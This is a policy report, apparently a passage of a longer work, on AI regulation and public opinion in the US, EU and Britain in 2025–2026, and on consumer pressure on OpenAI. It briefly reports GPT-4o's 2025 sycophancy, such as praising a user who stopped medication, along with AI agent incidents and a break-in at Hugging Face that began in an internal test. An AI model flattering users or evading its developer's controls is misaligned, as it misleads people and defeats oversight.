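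A federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, but a president's instructions to his own officials do not, so the order worked indirectly. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In a Fox News poll that month, which Public Citizen also cites, about one in ten voters thought the president should be the one to regulate AI.

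Two more attempts followed in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot override state law.

The order did not stop the states from legislating. The Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by June 2026, state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Republicans sponsored some of them, and Illinois passed its safety bill almost unanimously. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, the kinds of law that voters most wanted to keep.

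Colorado may be an exception. Broadband Breakfast reported that the state's 2024 AI Act faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. However, the Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no sign of taking any state to court under the order. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law that relies mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits may have hastened this, but they were probably not the only reason, because Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025.

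### From a ceiling to a floor

Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more of developers than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules. In 2026 the leading House bill changed from a ceiling to a floor.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. In exchange, developers with over $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Those penalties could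 have far exceeded SB 53's maximum of $1 million, so the draft offered a real trade rather than simply deregulating the industry.

Safety groups rejected the trade. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the existing state laws into a ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. ARI had already begun running ads in Trahan's home state that urged her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

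Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's supporters still wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But the bill barred new state obligations on developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal floor. The alliance would be hard to dismiss as partisan, since it included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies.

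On November 19, Trahan published a revision that adopted "floor preemption". Obernolte has not joined the new version. Even a floor could cause disputes over whether a state law is more protective than the federal one or merely different, and developers could ask the courts to rule that it is merely different.

Trahan's change came after ARI's advertisements, a summer of AI agent incidents and an election that gave Democrats control of the House. It is impossible to tell which of these mattered most.

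### The bills of late 2026

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress when Politico published the text on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would test the models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

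Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, even though Anthropic had supported California's. The Next Web reported in October that, after the criticism, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The pressure for this change came from safety advocates who read draft bills, as most of the public had probably never heard of the draft.

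*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. They were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

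| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main limit on developers | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Registered independent evaluators | Government can block a model only for an imminent risk of specified kinds | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release | Keeps stronger ones |
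| SAFE AI | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the earlier worked example, this would raise L, the developer's potential loss, when the harm falls on third parties. SAFE AI is also the only one that deals directly with the pace of AI. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, so the government could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is the closest any of the bills comes to the slowdown that majorities favored in the autumn polls.

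Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

### Do legislators follow the public?

The sponsors of these bills give different reasons for them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs mentions that Americans are "rightly concerned", while Beyer points to recent incidents and expert warnings. Senator Adam Schiff also relies on warnings from experts and AI executives in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). But politicians rarely admit to following polls, and some are clearly thinking about voters. Trahan and a Republican congressman, Nathaniel Moran,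 have each published an article advising their own party to respond to voters' worries about AI before the 2028 election.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether Congress pays attention to AI when the public does. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of the two Congresses that sat in those years. He used keyword lists to find messages about innovation, competition with other countries, and ethics, which included bias, safety and inequality. Then he counted the messages each week and tested whether the public's counts predicted those of Congress.

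When the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically varied, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, 22% above their average. The effect of Congress's tweets on the public's was only about 2%. A second analysis, which tested whether earlier weeks predicted later ones and included New York Times coverage, also found that the public led Congress.

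The result held for tweets about innovation, where the increase was 20%, but not for the other two topics. For ethics, the estimated increase of 13% was not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence over Congress's attention to AI's ethical and social effects, the subjects on which advocates of public participation most want legislators to listen.

That exception is uncertain because members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week about AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The gap between 13% and 20% could also be due to chance. Over the three years, the share of AI tweets about ethics grew from almost none to about half in Congress, but rose only slightly, to 8%, among the public. Legislators evidently learned about ethical problems, perhaps from researchers and advocacy groups.

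The main finding also has limits. People who tweet with "#AI" are not a cross-section of voters, and many probably work in technology. A news event could prompt both groups to tweet in the same week, and Schiff cautions against treating the results as proof of causation. He also cites Barberá and colleagues' study of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities. Above all, a legislator who tweets about AI may still vote against what the public wants.

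In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes, whom they called average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile of income, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it.

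When Gilens and Page considered the views of average citizens alone, those views predicted policy fairly well. But their estimated effect almost vanished in a statistical model that also included affluent citizens and interest groups. The estimates were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, where 1 would mean that a policy was certain to fail at a group's lowest level of support and certain to be adopted at its highest.

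Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same policies. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals in the same data. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This overlap in opinion also makes it hard to determine statistically which group the government is following.

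Gilens answered that such agreement gives ordinary people "democracy by coincidence", where they get what they want only when richer people want it too. This is a good answer in principle, but when the two groups disagree, they get their way nearly equally often, which suggests that the affluent have a much smaller advantage than the original estimates imply.

Neither side's data settle the question for AI. The original study ends in 2002, and someone at the 90th percentile of income is a well-paid professional rather than the owner of an AI company. The finding about interest groups is more relevant. Voters were on the winning side of the preemption fight in 2025, but they had unusually well-placed allies against the technology companies, including governors, attorneys general, child safety groups and musicians, who could lobby in ways the public could not.

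### Blocking a law and passing one

Gilens and Page also found that American government strongly favors the status quo. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. One reason is that a bill has to pass many stages, and opponents can stop it at any of them. If a bill had an independent 70% chance of passing each of five stages (a committee, the House, the Senate, agreement between the two chambers, and the president's signature), its chance of becoming law would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

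This advantage helped the states defeat the moratorium, and it has since helped companies that oppose federal safety rules. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on a joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other proposals included a "kill switch" for AI and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. The public agreed that Congress should act, but this did little to help lawmakers choose among the proposals. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*,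 reported that lawmakers could agree on little despite growing pressure to act.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither preemption nor a safety law for advanced AI, and state laws remain in force. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors of the three proposals will have to start again. The next Congress should be more receptive. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills and call powerful AI executives to testify once they take control of Congress. In October, Cantwell published an outline built on six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

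Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. No AI law is likely to pass without many more Republicans, so Maloy's support for SAFE AI matters more than a single vote normally would. Democrats can hold hearings without any Republican votes, so the executives will probably have to testify whether or not any of the bills becomes law.

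## Europe and Britain: wide support for rules, and what followed

American voters can at least press the governments that have authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People in Europe and Britain use these companies' models too and support regulation about as strongly, but their governments have less power over the developers.

### What people in seven countries prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was above the neutral midpoint of 4 in every country. Support did not depend on whether people leaned left or right, or on how much they trusted their government.

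Like the 2018 American question about careful management, this one is easy to agree with. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore added an experiment that made people choose between invented proposals for regulating AI. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each for workplaces, policing and warfare, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

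| Country | AI requires regulation (mean, 1–7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but uncertain | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
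| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, but uncertain | No clear preference | International |

Across all seven countries, aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. This understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, the result implies that people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

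The preference for safety was about equally strong for workplaces, policing and warfare. People had no clear preference about whether governments or firms should write workplace rules, but they preferred governments for policing and the military. They favored international rules most strongly for warfare, where one country's restraint is of little use if its enemies don't share it.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand", and that the American approach fits public preferences worst and the European Union's fits them best. The evidence for this is good on safety but weaker on the other two features, where preferences were slight and differed between countries. They also found that people with degrees, high incomes and professional jobs put less emphasis on safety than others. Most ministers, officials and lobbyists belong to that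 group, which may help explain why policy leans further toward innovation than the public does.

### Who wants rules in Germany

In June 2023 the polling company Forsa telephoned a random sample of 1,506 people in Germany for the federal government. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help predict one another. Each answer has a table of probabilities that depends only on the answers whose arrows point to it, so the researchers could fix one answer and calculate how the probabilities of the others would change.

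The best predictor of support was a person's opinion of the EU's AI law, which was still a proposal. It accounted for 33% of the variation, compared with 13% for voting intention and 12% for having recently seen AI in the media. Age, sex, education and income explained almost none of it. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought they were too strict. Because the sample had so few opponents, the network mainly explains how the tenth of Germans who were not in favour differ from the rest.

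Opinions of the EU law were closely linked to the fear that AI will become uncontrollable. Of those who strongly felt this fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed that AI would become uncontrollable. Nearly everyone wanted some legal requirements, and the fear barely affected this. It seems instead to influence how strict people want the rules to be.

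A single survey cannot show which opinion came first. People may want stricter rules because they fear AI, or fear AI because the rules seem weak, and the researchers ruled out some directions of influence before they began. Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, but just 8% answered "don't know" when asked to judge them. Many were probably expressing a general attitude to AI rather than an opinion of the law's contents.

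### Hope, nervousness and trust around the world

The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index compares several international surveys. In the largest survey of general attitudes, the polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. On average, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. People in China and Southeast Asia were the most hopeful, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Nervousness rose fastest in India, by 14 points in a year.

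Trust follows a similar pattern. In Singapore, 81% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76% in Indonesia, 49% in Germany, 39% in Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, also found broad support for regulation but only low to middling trust in companies, and often in governments, to do it well.

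These comparisons depend on who answers online surveys. In poorer countries, people who join online panels tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Only 5% of Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample had a low level of education, so they had to give some of these respondents 17 times the average weight. By a standard approximation, the weighting makes their 2,060 Indian interviews about as precise as 300 equally weighted ones.

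People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to answering habits rather than stronger support. China's first place in the table above may therefore mean little. Respondents in an autocracy may also hesitate to criticize government rules. A pooled average also gives Germany as much weight as India, which has about 17 times as many people.

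Surveys of the same country can produce very different results. In the spring of 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew that they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, while 31% told Ipsos that they trusted it to do so responsibly. A 13-point difference between countries could easily come from survey methods, but the 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States is too large to dismiss this way.

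### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Part of it regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots. Their developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

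These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. A $600 million fine would deter the early release worth $500 million in the earlier example only if the developer thought the chance of having to pay was above 83%.

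The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit decisions. These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law also gave companies that already sold AI systems in Europe four more months to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

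Businesses had asked for more in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the official reason for the eventual delay was to give companies technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is reasonable, because a company can't easily follow a rule before anyone has settled how to measure compliance, but the delay also gave companies much of what they had wanted.

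The amendments did not all favor industry. They left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, and they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. As with American preemption, protections for children survived a campaign to reduce regulation.

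Polls from the period don't clearly show whether the public supported the postponement. Lundgren and Tallberg interviewed Germans a month after the Commission proposed it and found one of the strongest preferences for safety in their study. But in a survey by Ipsos and Google around the same time, also in the AI Index, 63% of Germans and 65% of people in France put innovation ahead of regulation. There, innovation meant advancing "science, medicine, and other fields", while regulation meant protecting industries that AI might affect. Lundgren and Tallberg offered a choice between protecting people from harm and promoting innovation in AI. Each question makes one side sound more appealing, and neither measured whether people would accept a delay until standards were ready.

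So far, the EU has used its powers over developers mostly to ask questions. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

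*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which safety groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and fines where necessary. They warned that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own statements, which the EU often lacks the means to check. California has the same problem with SB 53, although the EU has stronger powers to solve it.

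### Britain's promised law

Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed, so its government has had to decide for itself whether to regulate developers. In a 2022–23 survey by the Alan Turing Institute (2023), 62% of people in Britain said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations guided its use. Two years later the figure was 72% in a survey of 3,513 UK residents, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). NatCen, a research organization, describes the 72% as supporting such laws, but the question was about comfort, and someone can find a law reassuring without caring much whether Parliament passes it.

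The same surveys asked who should make sure that AI is used safely. The share choosing an independent regulator rose from 41% to 58%. In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, published a poll of 1,928 adults. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of them supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58%, because the earlier surveys asked people to choose between a regulator and other answers, such as the companies themselves.

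Majorities also support more specific proposals. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 74% supported giving regulatory powers to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, and 73% favored halting the quick development of superintelligence. YouGov conducted the survey, but ControlAI campaigns for such measures, so the poll's wording deserves the same suspicion as that of the American advocacy polls.

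Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) contrasts that promise with the government's later retreat. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, but the retreat is undisputed. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the institute's 89% result came out a day after the technology minister effectively dismissed a general AI bill for the foreseeable future.

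The AI agent incidents of 2026 increased the pressure to legislate. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still refused in the autumn to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centers and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. A lawyer Breese quotes called this an overstatement, since copyright owners normally have to sue and a developer can buy licenses.

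A more basic weakness is that British copyright law does little to restrict AI training in other countries. The photo agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. Narayan's ban would therefore not stop a company from building superintelligence in Texas.

On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* states that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. AISI is not a regulator and depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of a duty to report incidents and of a power to halt a model. Two and a half years after Labour's promise, Britain had fewer legal powers over AI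 developers than California.

In October the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But on December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he warned such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his reason, that the United States and China dominate development.

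British voters hold a clear view and have a Parliament that could act on it, so two of the four conditions are met. Ministers seem to fear losing access to AI more than disappointing those voters, and they may have judged the voters correctly. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of the public uses AI every week despite its worries. Many of these people would be annoyed if a new law took away their chatbot.

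### Pressing a developer in another country

A country can regulate a foreign developer by setting conditions for selling to its people. The EU's AI Act does this, and the law firm Cooley says it applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market. A government has more leverage when its market is worth more to the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose $800 million by leaving Britain and $5 billion by leaving the EU, and that a mandatory test would cost it $1 billion in delays and lost sales. The developer would leave Britain if Britain alone required the test, but it would comply if the EU required it.

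This supports Reynolds's fear, but only for rules that go beyond what larger markets demand. Once the developer had paid for the test to satisfy the EU, giving the results to a British regulator too would cost little. Britain could copy the EU's requirements without much risk of losing access, or agree on a common test with several other countries whose combined market is large enough.

Developers sometimes withhold products. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Meta mainly objected to data protection law rather than the AI Act. Europeans lost access to some models, and Meta released them elsewhere without changing them to suit European regulators.

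OpenAI's dispute with Italy the year before improved ChatGPT for users worldwide, though most of the changes were local. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. It then gave all users a setting to keep their conversations out of training. But it offered a form for objecting to the use of personal data only to Europeans, and it introduced an age check only in Italy.

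The AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content may be having an effect beyond Europe. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), more than 180 organizations have signed the EU's code on marking such content, including OpenAI, which has extended its hidden watermarks and content labels to audio. OpenAI described these measures alongside general practices such as testing before release, which suggests that it does not limit them to Europe. But OpenAI was already labeling some images in 2024, so the Act can be only part of the reason.

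The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". It is most likely when making one version of a product for everyone is cheaper than making several. Developers can easily confine an age check or an objection form to one region. Safety tests can have wider effects because developers usually train one model for all markets, so a flaw they fix for European regulators is fixed for everyone. The Act's duties on the most powerful models could protect people outside Europe too, if the AI Office enforces them.

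Market access gives Europeans much less influence over what happens before a developer sells anything. A threat to close the European market can do little about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. To control development, Europeans and Britons need the cooperation of the countries where the developers work.

Britain and the EU are both seeking global rules for AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to promote a global code for AI. The EU had failed to persuade Trump to back a global agreement, but it has renewed its push since the American midterm elections weakened him. Europeans who want AI restrained therefore depend partly on how Americans vote.

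## OpenAI's customers and the lawsuits against it

When a developer has rivals, its customers can pressure it without waiting for a government to act. OpenAI has many users to lose. *Media Monitor* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users across all its products. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the company had expected to reach that number sooner but faced stronger competition.

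This growth came while AI was unpopular. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. About half used chatbots, more than double the share in 2023, and a quarter used them daily. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one. (Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it* incorrectly reported that "most" people expected AI to make society worse.) Young adults' opinions of AI have worsened fastest. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% two years earlier.

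### Why people use what they distrust

In *People really hate AI, so why can't they get enough?*, an analysis for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2026) thinks it unlikely that the people who dislike AI and the people who use it are different people. The Rutgers survey described earlier supports him, since daily users of AI were about as likely to be worried as everyone else.

Heaven's explanation is that people resent the way companies push AI into every part of life more than they resent the technology. The very low trust in AI companies' leaders fits this. But people would still worry about jobs and privacy if companies pushed AI less aggressively, so resentment of the industry is probably only part of the explanation.

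Brennan, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, argues that many people use AI because they can't avoid it. Google puts an AI answer above its search results, and a company's helpline may connect callers to an AI agent. Such unavoidable use accounts for some of the use that surveys record, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT's popularity well, because people have to open ChatGPT themselves.

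A simpler explanation is that people benefit from their own use of AI, while most of the harm they fear comes from everyone's use combined. A translator who expects AI to lower her pay would not prevent that by refusing to use it, and she might lose work to translators who do. She can fear AI, use it every day and vote for a candidate who promises to restrain it without contradicting herself.

Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This doesn't establish that using AI makes people afraid of it, because wealthy countries also have more of the office jobs that AI threatens.

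General worry about AI has not kept people away from ChatGPT. But Heaven thinks consumers have more influence over AI than they had over social media, because they have alternatives. People who leave ChatGPT mostly lose saved conversations, whereas leaving a social network means losing contact with friends there. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's customers used this influence on specific decisions.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn and restored

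In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of absurd flattery. The model praised a joke business plan and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the company started withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI said on May 2 that customers' ratings had helped cause the problem. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In a trial before the release, users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users'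 response.

Customers' ratings therefore encouraged the flattery, and their complaints later led OpenAI to withdraw the update. A rating records whether someone enjoyed an answer at the time, whereas the people who complained had seen the answers side by side on social media and could recognize a pattern. The update was also easy to withdraw because OpenAI still had the previous version. Aschenbrenner's critics expected developers to quickly fix embarrassing failures that everyone could see, and this episode fits that expectation.

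In August 2025 many customers pressed OpenAI to bring back a model that was more sycophantic than its replacement. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In the company's tests for sycophancy, less than 6% of GPT-5's replies were sycophantic, compared with 14.5% of GPT-4o's. Many users protested the removal, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to give paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, and it was back within a week. OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer", though it reported that this had not increased sycophancy.

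Some of the protesters had ordinary complaints, such as GPT-5's writing style or its early faults. But those who missed GPT-4o's constant approval wanted the quality that had alarmed people in April. They also had the most reason of any customers to care, because the model had become part of their daily lives. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day.

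### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, began in January 2026, before OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon. Its organizers said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by a group that supports tech whistleblowers, that they started it after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to a super PAC supporting Trump. They want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They don't oppose AI in general.

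The campaign grew quickly at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without assurances on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 27 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified systems. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used Sensor Tower's estimates to measure the reaction. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often as the day before. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

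| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Friday, February 27 | +14% | +37% |
| US downloads, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday, March 1 | −5% | +8% |
| Global daily users, Monday, March 2 | +3% | +10% |

The headline uninstall figure overstates what OpenAI lost, because uninstalls rose from a normally low level and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Some of the weekend fall in ChatGPT's daily users was probably routine, because people use it for work and school. Its American daily users were down only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

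Anthropic gained more, relative to its size. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on February 28, and on March 2 it passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude's free users had increased by more than 60% since January and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. The boycott cannot explain all of this, because Claude had already risen from 124th in the App Store on January 28 to the twenties by February 22, several days before OpenAI made its agreement.

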